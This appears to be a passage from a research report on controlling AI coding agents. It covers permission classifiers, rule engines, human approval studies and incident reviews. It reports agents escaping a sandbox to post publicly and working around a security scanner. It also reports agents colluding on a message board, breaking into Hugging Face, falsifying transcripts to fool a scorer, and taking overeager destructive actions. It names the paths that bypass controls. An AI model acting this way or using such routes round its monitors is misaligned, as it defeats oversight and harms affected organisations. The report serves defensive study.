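However, the researchers tested only replayable runs made up entirely of actions Tether could model. This excluded runs with database operations or background processes, which Tether can block but can't follow in detail. It also excluded attacks in which only the content is harmful, such as a damaging change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, which rules about data flows can't provide.

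The 4.7% is probably optimistic as well, because the researchers repeatedly revised the shared rules against benchmark runs until the rules no longer blocked too much harmless work. As with the payment rule that fitted its own log perfectly, a fairer test would use tasks that weren't used to write the rules.

Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task didn't call for, such as edits made while installing software. A company might want to know about those anyway. Another 17 happened when an agent searched many files at once and opened secret ones in the process. Tether can detect that a program opened a file but not whether it used the contents, so it treated the contents as used and blocked later actions.

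### Which actions reach a check

FORGE and Tether can enforce their rules only on actions that reach them. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how many actions reach the controls that companies can already install. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a remote tool, starting a program or giving a job to a scheduler. They also described eight arrangements of controls, ranging from none to enforcement in the kernel.

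Their software, guardscope, first examines a control's source code to predict which paths it can check. It then replays a fixed set of 15 actions through a real agent harness, without a language model, so every control faces the same actions. Before the test starts, the control must refuse an action its rules forbid, which confirms that it is running. A separate sensor in the kernel records what actually happens.

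Guardscope compares the sensor's record with the control's and places each action in one of three groups. An action is "checked" if the control made a decision about it, "bypassed" if it took effect without a decision, and "prevented" if something other than the control's rules, such as a block on network access, stopped it.

The researchers ran all eight arrangements with a harness called Pi and also ran one of them with a second harness, OpenClaw. They tested two gateways, which are proxies for tool calls: Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and the open-source agentgateway. They also tested Pi's own permission checks and policy engine, and ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel.

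| Kind of action | Total | Checked by Pi's permissions plus Microsoft's gateway | Checked by ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Direct file, program, network and credential actions | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| All actions | 15 | 7 | 7 |

Eight of the 15 actions went unchecked in each case, but they were mostly different actions. If the two sets of checks simply added up, using both would leave only one action unchecked, a type of network message that ActPlane doesn't cover. This figure is calculated from separate runs rather than a test of the combination, but Toyoda and colleagues also recommend combining controls at different layers. By contrast, adding the gateway to Pi's permissions didn't widen coverage, because it only checked some of the same tool calls a second time.

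The unchecked share of a real agent's actions could differ from 53%, depending on what the agent does. It would be smaller for an agent that mostly calls tools and could be larger for one that mostly runs programs. The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the findings about the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. According to that analysis, five paths bypass every arrangement outside the kernel, including the one taken by a process that keeps running after the call that started it ends.

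Moving every check into the kernel solves only part of the problem. A kernel-level control can in principle check 13 of the 15 paths, but, like a kernel log, it has no information about an action's purpose. It could enforce "never open this folder" but not "email only the people the user named". Also, guardscope measures only whether a check took place, and a control with badly written rules could check every action and allow all of them.

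### Letting a model judge each action

Exact rules give the same answer every time, and a person can read them in advance. But they can't easily determine whether the user agreed to a particular action, a question auto mode leaves to its classifier. Anthropic reports that several companies run auto mode as their production default. According to the *Handbook*, it has been the normal starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page lists an exception for organisations using a configuration for US health-privacy law.

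Auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers. The first contains tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with actions that the user's narrow rules allow. These run immediately. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without the classifier checking them, because programmers can normally review and reverse them with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

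The classifier's fast first stage gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second stage reasons about the same material, but only for calls the first stage flagged.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. An agent's explanation might lead the classifier to allow a bad action, and a tool result, such as a web page, might contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest when the user's messages were removed as well, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

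Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, if an agent tries to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

When one agent delegates work to another, a separate check is needed because the second agent receives the first one's instruction as if it came from the user, so anything in it appears to have the user's approval. Auto mode therefore examines the instruction before the second agent starts, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. After the second agent finishes, auto mode reviews its actions and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

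The full set of error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026 also covers attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, from 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Because the second stage can only overturn flags from the first, it cuts interruptions sharply but more than doubles the misses.

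The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also leave out the hardest cases. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. The company says that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

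### A test built from ambiguous requests

Independent researchers measured a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) created AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for an agent to delete old git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request had a definite list of permitted targets, but the wording was often vague, and other people's jobs or files had similar names. They gave the requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and examined all 253 actions that would have changed something.

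| Actions | Unsafe actions | Share missed | Safe actions | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 70.3% | 69 | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0% |
| All | 142 | 81.0% | 111 | 19.8% |

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible because the two tests used different kinds of unsafe action. Anthropic used mistakes from ordinary work that somebody had noticed, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. If a user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the correct job and a colleague's job may differ by a few characters. The classifier probably did poorly partly because it doesn't receive tool results, which would include the list showing who owns each job.

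The file edits also raised the miss rate. Auto mode doesn't send edits within the project folder to the classifier, and 36.8% of the actions in the test were such edits. The researchers had put the records of jobs and stored files in that folder, so when an agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the records instead. On a real computing cluster, changing a local list wouldn't cancel a job. But edits to some project files, such as those that control a live website, can have serious consequences, and reversing an edit later doesn't prevent an outage in the meantime.

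Even excluding the file edits, the classifier missed 70.3% of unsafe actions. Anthropic uses the branch chore as an example of what auto mode would block, but 17 of the 22 unsafe actions in those tasks went ahead. Another Claude model decided which actions were unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain much of the result.

Auto mode also made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without any permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. This rate rose the most for restarting services, from 43.8% to 59.4%, and fell slightly for deleting stored files.

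Sistla and colleagues tested an open-source version of auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5, on the same runs as Tether. This version missed 29 of 344 attacks (8.4%) and blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. When they gave the model Tether's rules as text, it blocked 3.5% of harmless runs but missed 10.8% of attacks. Tether caught a larger share of attacks in both comparisons, though the test included only attacks that Tether could model.

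The miss rates of 8%, 17% and 81% come from versions of the same basic design, so no single figure is the miss rate of auto mode. A company whose agents work on clearly separated projects might expect something closer to the lower figures, while one whose agents handle shared jobs with similar names has more reason to worry about the highest. To estimate its own miss rate, a company would have to test the classifier on requests and mistakes from its own work.

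### After a refusal

Even a false-positive rate of 0.4% adds up over a long run, because it applies to every call that the classifier judges. If errors were independent, a harmless run with 100 such calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong refusal. If each refusal ended the run, about a third of such runs would fail, and users would have a strong reason to turn the checks off.

When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the refusal to the agent, so a mistaken block usually requires only a single retry, according to Anthropic. The agent also receives the reason and an instruction not to try to get around the block.

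In an experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, a group of agents studied drug safety using a US government database. The rules required an agent to register for approval before each session of queries. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because it blocked 40 attempts and returned a message identifying what was missing. The agents then registered and tried again, and they still reached the correct answer in all 15 trials. The average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9.

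Those refusals did little harm because the agents had a permitted way to continue. Under the strictest FORGE rules on AgentDojo, an agent that had read any untrusted content often had no permitted way to finish, and it completed only a third of its tasks. Tether can create the same problem when a broad search opens a secret file and restricts the agent for the rest of the run. Systems that track confidential data often let an authorised person lower a confidentiality label after checking that the data is safe to release. Sistla and colleagues left this out because their tests didn't need it, but they say it would be easy to add.

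Retrying also creates a risk, because an agent might respond to a refusal by looking for another way to complete the task. Some agents in AmPermBench did this when a command was missing. They edited records instead, though they weren't trying to evade a control. The next check should therefore consider what an action would do rather than which command the agent used. Anthropic instructs its classifier to do this, including when an agent runs a script it wrote earlier. Tether does this by observing the command's effects.

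If the refusal names a missing step, such as an approval or a security scan, the agent should complete that step and try again. If there is a clearly safer way to do what the user asked, the agent should use it. For example, an agent that can't delete shared branches could list the ones that look old and leave the deletion to the user. The agent should not look for another tool that produces the forbidden result.

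An agent also shouldn't leave work half done. Tether discards all changes from a refused command, so the next attempt starts from a clean state. Most controls stop only the refused call, so if an agent has already moved half of a company's records when a control refuses its next call, those records stay moved. The agent would do better to request permission for the riskiest step before starting the others. If a control unexpectedly refuses a call and the agent has no safe way to continue, it should stop, report what it has and hasn't done, and ask a person to decide.

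## Asking a person to approve an action

An approval step pauses an agent until a person accepts or refuses a proposed action or plan. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval steps in 15 of 21 agent products as of April 2026. They argue that software can't replace the person, because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out facts that only the user has and that no model can recover.

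To prevent harm, the software has to pause for approval before the right actions. Railway deleted PocketOS's database without asking anyone to confirm. The request has to show what the action will do, which the text `python setup.py` doesn't. The reviewer needs enough time to read the request and enough knowledge to judge it, such as who owns the computing job that the agent wants to cancel. Finally, the software has to carry out only what the reviewer approved.

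The pause also has to be part of the software rather than an instruction to the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how well people review permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor's set-up replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

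| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89.0%. The testers rarely made up for the classifier's mistakes, blocking only 5.2% of the commands it let through, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier also looked more ordinary to people. (The 5.2% and 14.6% are calculated from the totals Anthropic published and its figures for where tester and classifier disagreed.)

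Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 or more prompts may have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

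Anthropic makes the product that did better, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. The commands were also plainly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. In Ji and colleagues' test, where safety often depended on who owned a job or a file, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it judged. A user who knew which job was theirs might have caught more.

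These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. But programmers would have to catch commands like these more than six times as often as the testers did to match the classifier.

### What an approval rate shows

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve them by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to show this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if the agent mostly asked to do sensible things.

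Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and r the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − hd − (1 − h)r

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers refuse 3% of harmless requests because they want the work done differently. A reviewer who caught every harmful request would approve 96.9% of all requests, and one who caught none would approve 97.0%. Distinguishing between them requires test requests whose correct answer is known. The planted commands are therefore much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

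Users reject only 3% of single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. One explanation is that people read plans more closely. A plan appears once, describes the work in plain language, and is easy to change before the work starts.

A plan also gives people more to object to. If a plan covers 16 actions and reviewers have an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, they will reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39), even if they are no more attentive. People probably reject many plans because they want a different design, rather than because they see something dangerous. To learn whether people review plans better, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

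Reviewers often can't judge an action on its own. A command that deletes a folder may be the last step in moving its contents elsewhere, or it may be a mistake, and a prompt that shows only the command doesn't help the reviewer tell which.

### How programmers decide

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about handling requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

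Most respondents said their attention depends on the request. About 77% check more carefully when the request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when it is unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate. One interviewee complained that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

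The volunteers were describing their own habits and may have flattered themselves. But nearly half of programmers could read their approval requests carefully and still miss most dangerous commands, because people can read a command without knowing what it will do.

Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. Someone who clicks "allow" 20 times before a deadline may be tired or in a hurry, which is another problem for software that learns rules from people's approvals.

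Many users turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, along with demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290, and most of these failures occurred because nobody was reviewing individual actions. In 80 of the 105, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompt was too uninformative to support a decision (a few reports fall into both groups).

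People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a lost draft, and a user who refuses a bad deletion seldom reports it, so 105 in 290 isn't the share of all file damage that better review could prevent. User review was also the least common of the three kinds of cause. The researchers found a failure by the model in 168 reports and a failure of the harness's own safeguards in 218.

### Showing what the action will do

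An approval prompt can describe the next action accurately and still leave out information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and filename all look fine, and the reviewer can't tell from the request that the file contains the invoice rows the user said not to send.

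The researchers tested four ways of presenting approval requests to 80 volunteers, with 20 people per interface. Each person made 12 decisions, and half the requests were harmful. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

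| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of the last step, from the log to the combined effect, is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, this step reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain a long chain.

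Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for Anthropic's testers. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. The studies involved different people and kinds of harm, but in the two with better results, harmful or unrequested actions made up at least a third of the requests. People who find a problem every few minutes have a reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, as they would be in most workplaces.

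Better displays also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 1,000 requests would take about 4.5 hours with the short description and 9.2 hours with the combined effect. A company could have someone review a few payments a day this way, but not every file an agent edits.

The statement of the combined effect also has to be correct. It always was in the experiment, but when the researchers tested the software that would produce it, the software identified only 89% of 120 harmful requests. A reviewer who has come to rely on the statement might approve the requests the software missed more readily than if there were no statement. The researchers recommend testing people with deliberately wrong statements, but they haven't done so yet.

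### Approving exactly what runs

Showing a person what an action will do is useless if the software does something else once they approve it. Effect binding ties an approval to one specific action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares it to European rules for online payments, under which the code that confirms a payment works only for the amount and payee the customer saw.

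In this design, the agent sends each tool call to a gateway, a separate program that the agent doesn't control. The gateway writes the call in a standard form that includes every argument, then computes a fingerprint of that form. It builds the approval card from the standard form rather than from the agent's own description. If the user accepts, their phone signs the fingerprint, and the gateway runs its stored copy of the call once. If the agent submits a changed call, the new fingerprint doesn't match the signed one, so the approval doesn't cover it.

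Kodathala and colleagues tested attacks that changed an action after approval or reused an old approval. Four of these attacks always succeeded when approvals named only a run or a session, but never succeeded against the full design. Of the eight software frameworks for running agents in which the researchers could test whether an approval was tied to a specific action, four allowed the action to change between approval and execution.

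The source of the text shown to the approver also matters. In one test, a user asks a compromised agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent adds a hidden recipient that it leaves out of its description. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the request when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the gateway's card, which listed both recipients. Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Excluding those cases, they refused about 2%.

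The approvers in the evaluation were language models or simple simulations of a person with assumed error rates, not real people. The 98% therefore can't be compared with the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, and it remains unknown how much the card would help a tired programmer.

Binding doesn't ensure that a reviewer reads the card. When the card included the agent's explanation, a simulated reviewer who believed the explanation let through 54% of attacks, as many as with no trustworthy card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. Binding also doesn't stop an agent from asking repeatedly until someone gives in. This worked on the simulated reviewer in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on the number of requests. Binding has no effect on actions that never reach a reviewer, such as when an agent splits a large payment into small ones that are each below the amount that requires approval.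 A limit on total spending stops an agent from getting around approval this way.

A refusal can be unclear in its scope too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from a coding agent before it stopped asking and carried on with the work. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. The researchers suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An agent that is refused access to a password file can still try to get the password elsewhere, unless the user rules out everything that needs the password.

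### When to ask, and whom

The fall in detection from 17% to 5% is a good reason to ask for approval less often, but doing so would probably achieve little by itself. If the testers had given every prompt as much attention as an early one, they would still have missed 83% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, when a model spared people some of the harmless requests, they were no better at refusing overreach than people who reviewed every request.

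Reducing the number of prompts can also remove some that might have stopped an attack. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the software asked about every action, 62% when it never asked, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successes under that last policy came from actions that no longer required approval. The ranking depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire, so it doesn't establish the best policy, but it illustrates that a designer has to choose which prompts to keep as well as how many.

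One way to choose which actions need approval is by whether they can be undone. Where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome of a file-damage report, the harm was at least partly unrecoverable in 40% of cases, took substantial effort to reverse in 29% and was easy to reverse in 31%. Their file system, YoloFS, makes more actions reversible by holding an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can delete or overwrite files without approval, and the user reviews the net result. The user must still approve each read of a sensitive file beforehand, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password.

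On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task, so the user would have to spot it in the final review. A list of changed files is easier to judge than a series of commands, but users may give a long list no more attention than they give the fiftieth approval prompt. YoloFS also covers only files, and it couldn't have held back the deletion at Railway, which took place on another company's computers.

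With plan approval, a person makes the decision at the start of the work. The best evidence for early review comes from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), in which 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. In one condition, people checked the work only at the end. In the other, the software also paused at points chosen to minimise expected total time, based on how often the agent erred and how long it took to check, find and redo a mistake.

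The extra checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Each check took 38% less time because people had to consider only the latest steps. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

This supports checking the agent's direction early. However, the study measured time, not whether the checks prevented harm, and people reviewed completed steps rather than plans. The agents also made a mistake in six of every seven tasks. With a more reliable agent, more checks would find nothing, so checking would save less time or none.

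A person reviewing a plan can't see the mistakes an agent will make in carrying it out. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's whole home directory, because the shell treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. A plan to remove one stray file would have looked harmless. Plan approval works best alongside rules that hold the agent to the plan and a separate check on any step that could do lasting damage.

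A second reviewer could catch what the first one misses, if the two make different mistakes. A second person wouldn't help much at the 13.6% detection rate Anthropic measured, because two people who each independently caught that share of dangerous commands would together catch about 25%. Adding the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from the testers' 143 to 943, only six more than the classifier's 937 alone. If the testers had been as good on the classifier's misses as on the other commands, they would have added about 17.

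People are more useful where the software lacks information. Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind their interface as a gate that blocked actions without a human reviewer. For one agent, the gate cut runs in which an attack took effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while harmless runs that finished fell only from 104 to 100. But when part of the record was missing, the gate blocked every action it couldn't assess, and only 77% of harmless runs finished. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person with a note of what is missing. They haven't tested this with people, but it would give reviewers fewer requests, each with a specific question.

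High stakes are another reason to involve a person, and the law sometimes requires human oversight however well the software performs. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the study if the reviewer sets aside time to examine one important change, but it makes much less sense if the change comes after fifty other prompts in the same session.

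## Changing the rules after an incident

Software checks and human reviewers both let some harmful actions through. An organisation can learn about its controls from each failure if it does more than ban the command involved.

Staff first need to preserve the record, before a log expires or someone rebuilds the affected machine. They then establish the cause and decide which control should have acted. They write a test that reproduces the failure and confirm that the existing controls fail it. They then change the rule, replay the incident to see whether the change works, and watch for the same failure in ordinary use.

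If the agent deleted the git branches because the user's request was vague, it should have asked a question. If the cause was a login that let any agent delete shared branches, the company should restrict the login. The company could test the fix by giving an agent the same request in a copy of the repository, then checking whether the shared branches are still there. Checking only for the original delete command would miss an agent that deleted the branches some other way.

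Staff can replay an incident in two ways. They can run the agent again in a reconstruction of the original situation, which tests the agent and the controls together, but the agent may not repeat the failure. They can also feed the recorded actions to a new monitor. This reproduces the failure exactly but tests only detection, because the agent can't react to a refusal and nobody has to answer the alert.

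A few clean reruns are weak evidence that a fix worked. If an agent misbehaved in 10% of runs before the fix, there is about a 12% chance that 20 reruns would all be clean even if the fix did nothing (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 clean reruns, or about 300 if the agent misbehaved in only 1% of runs.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the failures that followed.

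In the first incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

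In the second, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model deliberately worked around the scanner. It stated this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI points out that each step in such a run can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs and trained this model to remember them better. Finally, it added a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can halt it, whereas its March 2026 monitor of coding agents alerted reviewers rather than halting runs. When the new monitor halts a run, the user can examine the session and let it continue if the alarm was false.

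OpenAI then reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the ones they missed were low severity. It doesn't give the number of cases, the false-positive rate or the catch rate, which could have risen from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 95%. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat its original misbehaviour in the reruns.

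The severity ratings are open to question too. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out. In another, the model explored other running machines without good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

Anthropic treats a larger action of the same kind as a serious near miss. One of its agents tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors, but auto mode blocked both. A company that rates near misses by actual rather than potential damage will overlook some of the incidents most useful for designing new tests.

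Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time, though it didn't say how much people had used the model. It had also been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less. Each adjustment is another rule change, so the old cases need replaying afterward.

### What OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In its first disclosure of the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it had left the new safeguards off during the evaluation because it wanted to measure the models' ability to attack computer systems.

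That is a good reason to turn off safeguards that make a model refuse such tasks, but a weaker reason to leave out a monitor. A monitor that acted only when an agent left the test environment wouldn't have lowered any legitimate score.

OpenAI stored the agents' tool calls and written reasoning, and its package server, Artifactory, held the messages they sent one another. In its reasoning, one agent described attacking Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But OpenAI acknowledged in October that its monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running on these evaluations. The alerts in June and July came from its security tools.

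| Date in 2026 | Event | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package server | No sign that anyone noticed at the time |
| Late May | Agents use the message board and reach the internet without permission | One internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
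| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the server | Leaders of the response didn't understand the board's significance |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing about the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
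| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI also had the agents' reasoning but was slower to recognise the attack because nobody was checking those records for one.

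### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

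The investigation changed the explanation of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI had said the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test, ExploitGym. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up the board. But they believed that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

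Which fix would work depends on the agents' motive. The agents already had the answers, so keeping the answers out of reach would not address it. Many were stuck on tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and OpenAI's data support this as the explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

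Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, would address this cause directly. OpenAI's technical report identifies the problem but doesn't list either measure in its plan, which covers security, monitoring, alignment training and incident response.

Agents also falsified some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, METR found clear evidence that the tool calls or results shown weren't the real ones. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR warns that it could have missed subtler ones.

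OpenAI, by contrast, says that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that agents never edited a stored log, while METR is counting false results that entered the log as the agents worked. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own, so it didn't address the difference.

### The limits on the investigation

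Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also left out how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigation could therefore help establish what the agents did and why, but not which control should have stopped them.

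The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own staff. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they reported this limitation, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR estimates that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

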